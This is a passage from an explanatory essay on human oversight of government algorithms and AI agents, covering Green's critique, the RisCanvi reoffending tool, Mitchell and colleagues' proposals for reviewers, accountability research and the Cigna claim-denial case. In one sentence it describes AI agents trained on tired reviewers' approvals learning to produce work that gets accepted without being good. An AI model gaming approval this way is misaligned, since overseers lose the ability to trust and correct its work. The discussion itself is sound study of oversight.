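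Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people cannot carry out the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate system by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if the official almost never disagrees with the system. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the algorithm.

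RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, shows why this worries critics. According to sources that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. This low rate of disagreement does not prove that officials rely on it too much, since most of its other classifications may be sound. But Agudo and colleagues say officials do not see the 18% figure when using the system, so they have little reason to question a high rating.

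Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight but design AI agents around the overseer's needs. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves, and so become worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce work that tired people accept.

Their proposals include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, and practice regularly without AI. They also propose that nobody who gains from approval should act as reviewer. They expect these measures to work best in combination, but nobody has tested the combination. The evidence that oversight itself erodes skill is also preliminary and partly self-reported.

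Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow a changing plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that someone still needs the attention to read them and that better displays can't make up for shifts that are too long.

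Defenders of mandatory review can accept much of this criticism and still want a person to make the decision. When an AI refuses someone benefits or a loan, that person can question a human reviewer, who can hear new facts and reverse the refusal. This can be valuable even if the reviewer misses many errors. In Allegheny County, call workers could override the risk score because they had other information and the authority to act on it.

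Accountability may also make people check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. If so, a rule that names a responsible person could improve the review itself as well as give people someone to appeal to.

Holding someone responsible works less well when that person has no real control. Agudo and colleagues note that people credit the algorithm when a system succeeds and blame the human when it fails. In the Cigna case that ProPublica reported, doctors signed the denials, but a doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim cannot explain the decision to a patient. To hold someone responsible for that review, a regulator would also have to question whoever decided how many claims each doctor would sign.
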